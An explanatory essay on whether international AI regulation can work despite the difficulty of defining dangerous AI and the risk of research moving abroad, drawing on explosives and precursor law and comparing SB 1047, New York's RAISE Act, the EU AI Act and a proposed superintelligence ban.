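# Can international regulation of AI work if research can move abroad and the technology is hard to define in law?

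## The two objections to international AI rules

International regulation of artificial intelligence means rules that several states adopt together, by treaty or through matching national laws, to limit how people build or use AI systems. Proposals aimed at dangerous development range from safety tests before release to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Critics raise two objections to these proposals. The definition objection is that nobody can define in law what such a rule forbids, because a wide definition bans useful work, a narrow one misses the danger, and an order to "avoid danger" is too vague for developers to follow. The relocation objection is that restricted researchers will continue their work in a country without restrictions, so the restricting state loses an industry and the risk to the world remains.

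Both objections are older than the systems they now concern, and some of what their authors assumed about AI research no longer holds.

### How developers build a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and go into many products, so nobody can list its uses in advance. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer starts with random weights and runs the model over enormous quantities of text and other data, having it predict each next fragment. After each batch, a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the predictions more accurate. This training produces broad abilities that nobody specified individually. The developer then trains the model further on chosen examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers,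 until it follows instructions, writes software or declines certain requests. Other companies can adapt it again for their own products, usually for a small fraction of the original cost.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the most common designs, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, requires many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large data centres. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips.

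The finished model, by contrast, is a file. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, which is known as releasing open weights, anyone can download, run and adapt the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Development, use and the reach of a state

When a state regulates the use of AI, its rules apply to users in its own territory, such as a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI. Rules on development apply earlier, to the people who train the model, wherever they train it.

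The case for acting that early rests on harms that no court could repair afterwards. In the law review article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the attorney Matthew Scherer (2016) distinguished a loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, where no human can. Compensation after the event may be enough for a local loss, but he doubted that it would be effective against a catastrophic risk. Rules on how AI is used do not fill the gap either. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) thought that regulating applications would probably not carry over to basic research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains.

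International law recognises several grounds on which a state may regulate conduct, and three matter most here. A state can regulate what happens within its borders (territory), what its own citizens and companies do abroad (nationality), and foreign conduct that does substantial harm at home (effects). Competition authorities use the effects ground to fine foreign cartels. Enforcing a rule abroad is harder than making it, because a state cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre without consent. A rule based on nationality or effects is therefore enforceable only if those it regulates have assets, executives or customers within the state's borders.

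### Why a definition is hard to write

Scherer noted that any regulatory regime has to define what it regulates, but he found no accepted definition of AI even among experts. Definitions that name particular tasks become outdated, as chess was a yardstick of intelligence only until a computer beat the best human player in 1997. Definitions based on goals replace one obscure term with another, and if a goal is any end that someone can state precisely, even a stamping machine has one. A definition based on "acting rationally" includes the harmless computer opponents in video games but excludes an erratic program that is dangerous because it is unpredictable. Scherer settled for a definition he admitted was circular, that AI is a machine that performs tasks that would require intelligence in a human.

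Defining only dangerous AI in law is even harder than defining AI in general. General-purpose models are dual-use, meaning they have valuable peaceful uses and seriously harmful ones. The same weights may help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw no clear way to define what counts as dangerous AGI. They cited Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who argued that attempts to distinguish narrow AI from AGI had failed.

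The law professor John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that even scientists who wanted to obey a ban would struggle to do so, because nobody can predict which discoveries will drive the field forward in the long run. This is a particular problem for a criminal prohibition, since people should be able to know beforehand what the law forbids.

Scherer answered that lawyers write precise definitions for imprecise terms all the time. Any definition of AI would cover too much or too little, but legal systems accept that in other areas. This is a good answer when being covered by the definition has mild consequences. A registration duty that catches some harmless projects creates paperwork for their owners. A ban that is too broad stops legitimate research, and one that is too narrow leaves dangerous projects lawful. The definition therefore needs to be more precise when the consequences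 of being covered are more severe.

McGinnis's own alternative to regulation supports the point. He wanted the government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm humans, and he conceded that the government had no clear enough definition of that either. He proposed letting panels of computer and cognitive scientists choose among projects, as medical research funders do. So he accepted that experts can apply a standard that a legislature cannot define, at least when awarding grants. Some regulatory proposals also rely on expert judgment. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a draft treaty scheme by Grant Wilson in which a body of experts decides whether a line of research gives rise to a "reasonable level of concern". If it does, states must regulate the research or suspend it for a time. Scientists who lose permission have to stop, however, whereas those who lose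 a grant can look for other money.

### Why research might move

The relocation objection dates back at least to the early 1990s. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote then, in a passage Scherer quotes, that the competitive advantage of automation is so compelling that forbidding human-level AI "merely assures that someone else" will get it first. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", which meant deliberately abandoning the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Much of the later argument is a reply to Joy.

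McGinnis asked what would happen if states tried to put relinquishment into law, which would require specific prohibitions. If the United States adopted them alone, he thought, rogue nations would have more reason to develop the technology. If all states adopted them, each would need to verify that the others were complying, which he thought would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb programme uses few technologies and needs substantial infrastructure, whereas many routes lead to strong AI and the research "can be done in a garage". Institutions no richer than colleges were doing it. He called verification of a global treaty a "nonstarter", and doubted that a state could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

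Scherer described the same problem through four features of AI development. It can be discreet, needing little visible infrastructure; diffuse, with contributors in many places; discrete, with people building components separately and without coordination; and opaque, because outsiders may be unable to see how the components work. His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On a single day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to it, and the six who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. One country's rules for its own citizens would hardly affect a project like that. He also expected many large firms to move development offshore if the rules at home became too intrusive.

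Sotala and Yampolskiy worried that a single non-cooperating nation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They also reported the concern that restraint in some countries would encourage others to speed up, and James Miller's argument that most nations would break a treaty because secret programmes would be so easy to run.

These arguments mix up companies moving abroad, governments signing an agreement and then cheating, and rivals who were never bound using the time to catch up. Only the first is relocation. Leakage, in the strict sense, is only the share of a restricted activity that continues elsewhere because of the restriction, so cheating can badly weaken a rule even when there is little leakage. The remedies also differ, since cheating calls for inspection and relocation calls for some leverage over companies abroad.

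The idea that AI could be developed in a garage has held up least well, as Scherer himself suspected. Large companies were already buying AI firms (Google paid $500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014), and he reasoned that if computing power proved crucial, governments and big corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. Computing power did prove crucial for frontier models. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise thought that cutting-edge work tends to need investments large enough for others to notice, and they cited Gwern Branwen's observation that progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive, centralised factories. McGinnis's description still fits the adaptation of open weights and research into better training methods, which needs people more than buildings. Although a large data centre is hard to hide, a company can still build or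 rent one in another country. Evidence from other restricted industries can help show whether companies actually do this.

International regulation may be feasible even if bans are not. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), a reply to the same essay by Joy, agreed that global bans on dual-use technologies were not feasible, but concluded that the world needed more international regulation, with agencies to verify compliance and sanctions to back them. Hughes took as his model the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which oversees peaceful nuclear power while looking for weapons programmes. He cited as a warning the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate and which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated. Hughes and McGinnis disagree about whether states can build inspection that works,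 and the nuclear record, which both cite, gives some support to each.

### How vagueness gives research a reason to move

Suppose fifty states agree to forbid "the development of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human life". One regulator applies the phrase to every frontier model until its developer proves it safe. Another applies it only to models that tests have shown to help people make weapons. A company with offices in both countries can move its next training run to the more lenient one without breaking the law in either, since both governments are keeping the agreement as they understand it. The vague wording allows the two countries' rules to differ, which gives the company a reason to move.

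To deal with vagueness within one country, Scherer proposed that the legislature state the law's purpose and a specialist agency fill in the details. Across borders, this approach can make the problem worse, because fifty agencies may fill in the details in fifty different ways. A joint expert body would avoid that, but governments would have to give it power over their own industries, which they rarely do.

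A more precise definition solves only part of the problem. If the treaty bans a named technique, the ban is clear and nobody gains by moving abroad, but developers can look for a different technique with the same result, and according to McGinnis, there are many. Drafters therefore have to guard against both redesign and relocation, and wording that prevents one may encourage the other.

### What a rule needs in order to work

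A rule on development has to get through five steps, and failure at any of them can undo the rest.

1. Define the conduct, in terms that a developer can apply before starting and that regulators in different countries will apply alike.
2. Attach the duty to someone within reach. That may be the company that trains the model, but also the owner of the data centre or the supplier of the chips, who may find it harder to leave.
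3. Detect breaches. Inspectors can look for buildings, electricity use and chip purchases more easily than for ideas. Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, suggested machine inspectors that would have full access to a site and could report only violations, so that states need not fear for their secrets.
4. Impose a cost that outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. Declaring conduct unlawful does not achieve this by itself: a commenter in the forum thread *What could a policy banning AGI look like* recalled that American export rules once made it illegal to send strong encryption software abroad without actually preventing its export.
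5. Do all this in enough countries. Scherer thought a comprehensive AI treaty a remote prospect unless national regulatory systems came first or a strong consensus formed that AI poses a global catastrophic risk.

The number of countries that need to adopt a rule depends on the rule's aim, and people who argue about whether regulation can "work" often have different aims in mind.

The most demanding aim is a complete stop, in which nobody anywhere builds the forbidden system. A single state that declines to join (a holdout) can defeat it by hosting what the others forbid. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general but rejected permanent relinquishment, because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had given up for good.

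If the aim is delay, it is tolerable for some research to move abroad, provided that it goes more slowly there. The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss letting safety research get ahead of capability research, and admit that it is often unclear which work is which. They also report Goertzel and Pitt's view that governments may act only after a startling public breakthrough, when human-level AI might arrive sooner than a treaty could. A delay that holds back only careful developers could leave the world worse off. McGinnis had this fear about American restraint.

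The most modest aim is safer practice among the leading developers. A rule with that aim needs to cover only the few companies at the frontier, and relocation matters only if those companies would rather leave than comply. Scherer's own proposal was of this type. A public agency would certify AI systems as safe, and the makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability for harm. Those behind uncertified systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. The scheme contains no ban, so a developer covered by an imprecise definition could keep working, but at a higher legal risk.

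## How explosives law defines a dangerous material

Explosives are a good test of the objection that AI is too hard to define in law, because bombers use them but quarries and demolition firms also need them, and some of their ingredients are fertilisers or household chemicals. Legislatures have nevertheless regulated explosives for about 150 years. They have used four techniques, usually in combination: a list of named substances with a purpose clause, numerical limits, physical tests, and duties on the people who make and sell the material.

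Farmers spread ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, blasting companies mix it with fuel to break rock, and terrorists have made bombs from it. The compound is the same in each case, so a law that merely names it will either stop farmers from buying it or let terrorists buy it.

### Names and purposes

Section 3 of the British *Explosives Act 1875* first lists substances including gunpowder, nitro-glycerine, dynamite and gun-cotton. It then adds every other substance, similar or not, "used or manufactured with a view to produce a practical effect by explosion". The list gives makers of familiar products certainty, and the added clause covers products that chemists had not yet invented. Lawyers call this clause a purpose-based definition because it depends on what people make or use a thing for, rather than what it consists of. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a related rule for toxic chemicals,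 the general purpose criterion.

American federal law also defines explosives by their purpose. Section 841 of the federal criminal code (*Definitions*, govinfo) covers any compound, mixture or device "the primary or common purpose of which is to function by explosion". The Attorney General must publish at least once a year a list of the explosives covered, so a manufacturer can look up a product without waiting for a court to interpret the phrase.

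The two wordings treat a bag of ammonium nitrate fertiliser differently. Under the British one, the fertiliser is not an explosive in a farmer's barn, but it becomes one when somebody uses it to cause an explosion. The American test depends on what such a product is commonly for, so one bomber's plans do not make the fertiliser an explosive. The finished bomb is still an explosive because its primary purpose is to explode. A mixture of fuel and oxidiser intended for blasting can fall into a separate category, "blasting agent", if a standard test detonator cannot set it off unconfined. Congress also wrote another definition of "explosive" for bombings and related offences, so the word can mean different things in a licensing rule and a serious criminal charge.

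A purpose clause does not cover unintended danger. In 1947 a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which nobody had made or shipped to explode, blew up aboard a ship at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. Purpose is also hard to prove in advance, since a bomber and a gardener can buy the same fertiliser. Britain's *Explosives Regulations 2014* go a little way towards solving this by covering any "restricted substance", which means a set of ingredients that would form an explosive if mixed and that somebody has prepared for that purpose. A bomb-maker therefore cannot avoid the law by leaving the mixing until last, but the police still have to show what the ingredients were for.

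### Limits on concentration and weight

A numerical threshold avoids arguments about what a material is for. *The Ammonium Nitrate Materials (High Nitrogen Content) Safety Regulations 2003* (UK Government, 2003) apply to solid ammonium nitrate, alone or in a mixture, if the nitrogen it contributes exceeds 28% of the total weight and there are at least 500 kilograms of the material. Pure ammonium nitrate is 35% nitrogen, so the limit is equivalent to a mixture of about 80% ammonium nitrate. The regulations exclude anything that already counts as an explosive.

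Material over both limits remains legal, but its manufacturer must have a sample from every batch tested for resistance to detonation. An independent body certifies that the sample represents the batch, and an accredited laboratory does the test. If production continues for more than 92 days, each 92-day period counts as a new batch. When a sample fails, the manufacturer must notify the authorities and then blend the batch into something safer, reduce the risk in another way, or have a new sample tested.

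The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) also sets numerical limits, but its aim is to keep the ingredients of home-made explosives, known as precursors, away from the general public. People without a professional need may buy hydrogen peroxide at concentrations up to 12% by weight, or up to 35% if their member state chooses to license them. For nitric acid the two figures are 3% and 10%. The limit for ammonium nitrate is 16% nitrogen, equivalent to 45.7% ammonium nitrate, and no licence allows a member of the public to exceed it. A fertiliser that is 60% ammonium nitrate contains 21% nitrogen, so it falls below the British threshold for a detonation test, but a shop in the EU may not sell it to a hobby gardener. Both limits are precise, and they differ because the British one is mainly meant to prevent accidents and the EU one to prevent bomb-making.

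The EU chooses measures for a substance based on how serious the threat is, how much the substance is traded, and whether there is a concentration at which it is much less useful for explosives but still useful for ordinary purposes. Diluting a product does not always achieve this. The EU sets no concentration limit for acetone and eight other substances, and only requires sellers to report suspicious purchases, thefts and disappearances.

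Numerical limits are easy to apply but also easy to plan around. The British regulations do not cover a load of 499 kilograms, although it is chemically identical to one of 500. In the EU, some buyers have split their purchases across different times, quantities and concentrations to avoid notice. Others can switch to an unlisted substance, so it matters how quickly the list can change. The European Commission can change the limits or add substances to the reporting list on its own, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. But the EU needs new legislation to restrict sales of a substance that has no limit yet. A member state can restrict such a substance immediately in its own territory, but the Commission may order the state to lift the restriction if it finds it unjustified.

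Between July 2019 and October 2023, the Commission never used its power to change the lists. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023), which reproduces the Commission's report, officials considered several new substances and decided each time that no change was needed. The same report quotes a finding by Europol, the EU's police agency, that jihadist bomb-makers were using less of the explosive TATP and more mixtures based on other precursors. Several ingredients of those mixtures were already on the lists, so the lack of changes does not prove that the lists had fallen behind.

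### Tests of behaviour

The United Nations *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019) classifies materials by what they do. The main steps for a new substance are as follows.

1. The laboratory looks for explosive properties by giving a confined sample a shock from a standard charge, heating another under confinement and igniting a third.
2. It repeats these types of test under less stringent criteria, to find out whether the substance is too insensitive to belong in the class of explosives.
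3. It checks whether the substance is too unstable to transport, using impact, friction, heat and flame.
4. It assigns what remains to one of six divisions according to hazard. Some of these tests set off a single package, then a stack of packages, and then expose packages to a bonfire, to see whether the whole load explodes at once or throws dangerous fragments.

Laboratories do not follow this order strictly. They usually run the stability tests on a new substance first, because these need only small samples and so put staff at less risk.

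Even this system depends partly on purpose. The first question in the manual's flow chart is whether the substance was "manufactured with the view to producing a practical explosive or pyrotechnic effect", which is nearly the wording of 1875. A substance made for that purpose skips the tests for insensitivity and moves on to those for stability. Any other substance can be excluded from the explosives class even after showing explosive properties, provided that it has no hazardous effects in its packaging during the later tests. The manual treats a new package design as a new product because a fairly minor change in packaging can turn a lesser hazard into a mass explosion.

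The flow chart has a separate branch for the ammonium nitrate emulsions, suspensions and gels that companies use to make blasting explosives. A mixture that passes the tests for stability, shock and heat is classified for transport as an oxidiser, a substance that feeds a fire, and not as an explosive. The British regulations of 2014 take most of their definition of an explosive from the UN system, but they make an exception for these mixtures. They treat anyone who manufactures or stores one as manufacturing or storing an explosive, even if it is transported as an oxidiser.

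A test result describes only the sample under the conditions of the test, so fertiliser that resists detonation as sold may behave differently after a buyer mixes it with fuel. Test results also need interpretation. The trade association Fertilizers Europe's *Guidance of UN class of ammonium ntirate based substances* (2019) provides logic diagrams to help its members classify their products in the same way. The guidance relies in part on the industry's own interpretation of what the controls intend, so some disagreement is still possible even about a material that any equipped laboratory can test.

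The UN system makes it less likely that national agencies will apply the same rule differently. Governments can share the technical definition and still decide for themselves what follows from it. The United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* has reached its eighth edition, and the British regulations refer to the UN's transport recommendations "as revised or reissued from time to time". *The Control of Explosives Precursors Regulations 2014* followed the EU's lists in the same way, so when the EU changed its lists, British law changed without a new vote in Parliament. This keeps national definitions aligned, but a legislature has to accept future changes it has not seen.

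### Duties on makers and sellers

A broad definition does less harm when it triggers a duty rather than a ban, and much of explosives law consists of duties. In the United States, people need a licence to manufacture, import or deal in explosive materials, and a licence or permit to receive them. British companies need a licence to make or store explosives, and buyers generally need a police certificate that they are fit to acquire them.

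Under the EU regulation, a shop that sells restricted precursors to a business must ask for proof of identity, the nature of the business and the intended use. It must judge whether that use fits the business and keep the information for 18 months. A farmer who orders ammonium nitrate for his fields would pass this check. If a customer cannot explain the purchase, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash, the seller should be suspicious and must report the transaction within 24 hours. Online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions. The reporting duty applies to listed substances at nearly any concentration, so it also covers products below the concentration limits for sale.

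Plastic explosives are hard to detect because they give off very little vapour. Terrorists used them to destroy Pan Am flight 103 in December 1988 and a UTA airliner in September 1989. A convention signed in Montreal in 1991 requires states to make manufacturers add a detection agent, a chemical that security equipment can pick up more easily. The American law that implements the convention lists four such agents and sets a minimum concentration for each, between 0.1% and 0.5% of the finished explosive. It also defines a plastic explosive by its ingredients, vapour pressure and flexibility, so a manufacturer can tell whether the duty applies. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1443*, making, importing or possessing unmarked plastic explosives can count as a federal crime of terrorism if the offender meant to influence or coerce a government or retaliate against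 it.

The marking rule does not cover ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which is not a plastic explosive. It is also ineffective against people who make explosives at home, since they will not add a marker. Customer checks help against them only if shop staff know which products contain precursors, and many retailers of household products have not known this. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the EU-funded EXPEDIA project investigated additives that would make precursors harder to turn into explosives.

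### Whether precursor controls reduced attacks

The EU's first precursor regulation, which took effect in September 2014, let member states ban sales of restricted chemicals to the public, require a licence, or in some cases just register the buyer. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018), the Commission's argument for replacing that regulation, reported that the amount available to the public had fallen and that reports of suspicious transactions had risen. In some countries the police also recorded fewer cases involving precursors. One shop's report helped the German police prevent an attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt in 2015.

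Yet home-made explosives featured in the vast majority of terrorist attacks in the EU, including those in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. Deaths from bombings rose sharply in those two years, soon after the controls began. Determined attackers could still get the chemicals, and some reportedly registered their purchases under their real names. Registration does not deter a person who plans to die in the attack. Nobody knows how many attacks would have taken place without the controls, so the rise in deaths does not show that they were useless.

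The evidence on movement across borders is less direct. Because national rules differed, sellers in countries with lenient controls had an advantage, and sellers outside the EU did not have to verify that their customers were professionals. Trade also shifted towards online shops, partly because their checks were weaker. These incentives fit the relocation objection, but nobody appears to have counted the purchases that moved abroad because of the rules.

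The EU responded by making its rules more uniform. The 2019 regulation ended the registration option, set common ceilings for licences, and banned members of the public from bringing restricted precursors into a member state without a licence, even from another EU country. A buyer who finds a lenient shop abroad therefore breaks the law by taking the chemicals home without one. The regulation required the Commission to evaluate the new system by February 2026. Member states must supply yearly figures on suspicious transactions, thefts, licences and inspections, but those figures don't show whether a customer refused in one country bought the same thing in another.

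### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI law could use a list with a purpose clause by naming certain kinds of AI system and adding any model built for a forbidden purpose, such as attacking power grids. A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies, is similar to a concentration limit. Tests of what a finished model can do are similar to the UN's tests of how a substance behaves. Licences for developers, reports by cloud companies about suspicious customers, and hidden marks that identify AI output are similar to the duties on makers and sellers.

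Purpose is the weakest of these for general-purpose models, because a developer can truthfully say that it built the model for ordinary work. Such a model resembles ammonium nitrate fertiliser more than dynamite. Legislators regulated ammonium nitrate without trying to settle what it was really for. They set limits that trigger a test, required sellers to check their customers, and used purpose to decide cases in which somebody was making or using an explosive.

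Testing is hard to transfer from explosives to AI. A laboratory can test a sample of ammonium nitrate, and the result holds for the rest of the batch if the material is uniform. AI has an advantage here, since every copy of a model's weights is identical. But the UN tests cover a small number of physical stimuli, whereas a model can receive an unlimited variety of instructions, and testers may not find the ones that bring out a dangerous ability. An explosive's properties are also fairly stable, while a developer or customer can change a model's behaviour with further training soon after it passes, or connect it to tools that let it do more. Explosives regulators face a milder version of this problem when packaging changes, and they require a new classification. An AI regulator could require a new test after each major change, but it would have to know about the change, which is unlikely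 once the weights are public.

The most serious difference between explosives and AI models is that models can be copied. Explosives law depends on physical quantities. It sets weight limits and requires sellers to record amounts and report thefts. A stolen tonne of ammonium nitrate is missing from someone's stock, and whoever uses it has to obtain more for the next bomb. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy can be used repeatedly without a new supply. The equivalent controls on AI therefore have to apply mainly during training, before the weights spread.

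Explosives law also tolerates more failure than some AI proposals can. European governments kept and tightened their precursor controls after attackers evaded them, because making bombs harder to build is worthwhile even if some people still succeed. This is a reasonable precedent for AI rules meant to improve safety among known developers or delay dangerous work, but it gives much less support to a ban on superintelligence, which one violation could defeat.

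## Rules that forbid danger without defining it

A legislature could simply order AI developers not to create unreasonable danger, without the lists, limits and tests used in explosives law. The rule would be short, would never go out of date, and would cover training methods that nobody has invented yet. Critics usually object that developers could not tell from it what they are allowed to do.

A law that forbids "unreasonable danger" without defining it adds little to existing law. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an early AI safety bill, California already has a general duty of ordinary care, so people who injure others through carelessness can be liable. But victims can seek compensation only after they are injured. They then have to prove who caused the injury, and the defendant may be unable to pay. A statute can do more by letting public officials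 act before anyone is injured and by making developers keep records that would reveal carelessness.

### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), classified laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges a case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A court may have to find out how fast the car was going in either case, but the standard also requires it to decide how fast is too fast.

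Precise rules cost more to write than standards, because lawmakers have to study the problem first. Standards cost more to use, because people need advice to comply and courts have to work out what the standard requires. Suppose a rule costs $20 million more to prepare than a standard, and each decision under the standard costs an extra $500,000 in legal advice and litigation. The rule becomes cheaper after 40 decisions. Drivers together make that many decisions in seconds. Only a few companies train frontier models, though, and the technology may change before they have trained 40, so on cost alone a standard suits frontier AI fairly well.

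Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because it costs less to find out what a rule requires. Under a standard they may guess wrongly, so that cautious people give up lawful activities and bold ones break the law. AI companies can afford better lawyers than most drivers can, but lawyers predict court decisions from earlier ones, and no court has ruled on how much care a frontier training run needs.

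Rules are fairer in that people know beforehand what the law allows and officials have less room to favour anyone, but standards are fairer when cases differ in ways lawmakers could not foresee. Kaplow warned against confusing the choice between rules and standards with the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can contain many exceptions, so one that covers too much may just be too simple. With AI, however, lawmakers often do not know which exceptions to write, which is the best reason to let somebody decide later.

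### The wording of the laws

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. The bill covered models above a threshold of compute and cost. Before training one, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer also had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". After training, the developer had to test the model for such a risk. If the model posed one, the developer could not release it or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

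SB 1047 defined the harm much more carefully than the risk. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not. A developer would therefore have known fairly well which outcomes to prevent, but the bill gave no probability at which the risk became unreasonable.

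New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, did not let large developers deploy frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage, through one of those four kinds of weapon or through a model's own criminal conduct. "Deploy" covered the developer's own use of the model but not training, development or evaluation. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

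This prohibition never took effect either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

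The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the entire earlier text, including the deployment ban. The phrase "due care" now appears only in the opening statement of legislative intent. Instead of the ban, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), reports that the amendments also dropped a yearly outside audit, but the Senate print of the original act contains no audit clause.

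The amended New York act follows California's SB 53 of 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also makes large developers publish a safety framework and keep to it. The New York act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It penalises companies that break their own framework, mislead the public about the danger or fail to report, but it does not forbid anyone to create such a risk. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million at which these duties begin.

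Lawmakers wrote exact rules where they could. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the deadlines for reporting a safety incident. New York allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction,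 loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They agree to define levels of risk in advance, set criteria for what is acceptable, and continue development or release only if the model meets those criteria. Companies that do not sign must show the European Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

The proposal to prohibit superintelligence is much shorter than any of these laws. It comes from a public statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and signed by tens of thousands of people. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*).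 A note in the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence only by its abilities.

Unlike the laws, the statement would forbid a level of ability whether or not anyone had shown a particular system to be dangerous. Safety would matter only when people asked to lift the ban. They would then have to persuade the ban's supporters that lifting it was safe, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to prove a violation. As a political demand, the statement can leave the drafting to others, but anyone who turned it into law would have to say how to measure a scientific consensus and whether "public buy-in" means a vote, a poll or something else.

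| Text | Who first judges the danger | Who can overrule that judgment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer; an outside auditor checks compliance every year | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| RAISE Act as first passed | The developer | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53 | The developer, by thresholds that it wrote | Nobody directly; a court can penalise a broken framework, a false statement or a missing report |
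| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer, often by following the Code of Practice | The European Commission, subject to the EU courts |
| Superintelligence statement | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | Nobody named |

Under all four laws, the company makes the first judgment because it knows the most about its model. The European Commission has the most power to correct a bad judgment. It can demand information, test the model, order the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A New York court will have no such role under the amended act. If a company writes a framework that treats only extreme abilities as dangerous, and then follows it, no clause allows the attorney general to challenge the thresholds as too high.

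### Whether developers can obey such a duty

California's SB 1047 never required developers to prove their models safe in every possible use, though opponents said it did. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology called such proof "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agrees that nobody could provide it, since testers still struggle to discover everything a large language model can do. When opponents raised the objection, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The final version required "reasonable care" instead. Brookings suggests that the misreading probably contributed to this change.

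By replacing assurance with care, California's legislators made the duty easier to obey but less protective when nobody understands the model. A developer who has run every known test and is still unsure about a model might not have assurance, because assurance depends on the evidence. The same developer could well have taken enough care, since that depends on the developer's conduct.

Courts have long applied duties of care to new activities. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula. People are careless if they omit a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

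B < P × L

Suppose a developer could postpone a training run until better tests exist, at a cost of $200 million, and the accident it fears would do $1 trillion of damage. Postponing is then the reasonable choice if the probability of the accident is above 1 in 5,000. If the company's own experts give estimates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss is anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion, and the formula supports either decision. The complaint about vagueness is strongest here because nobody has the measurements that would give "reasonable" a definite meaning in this case, even though lawyers understand the word well enough.

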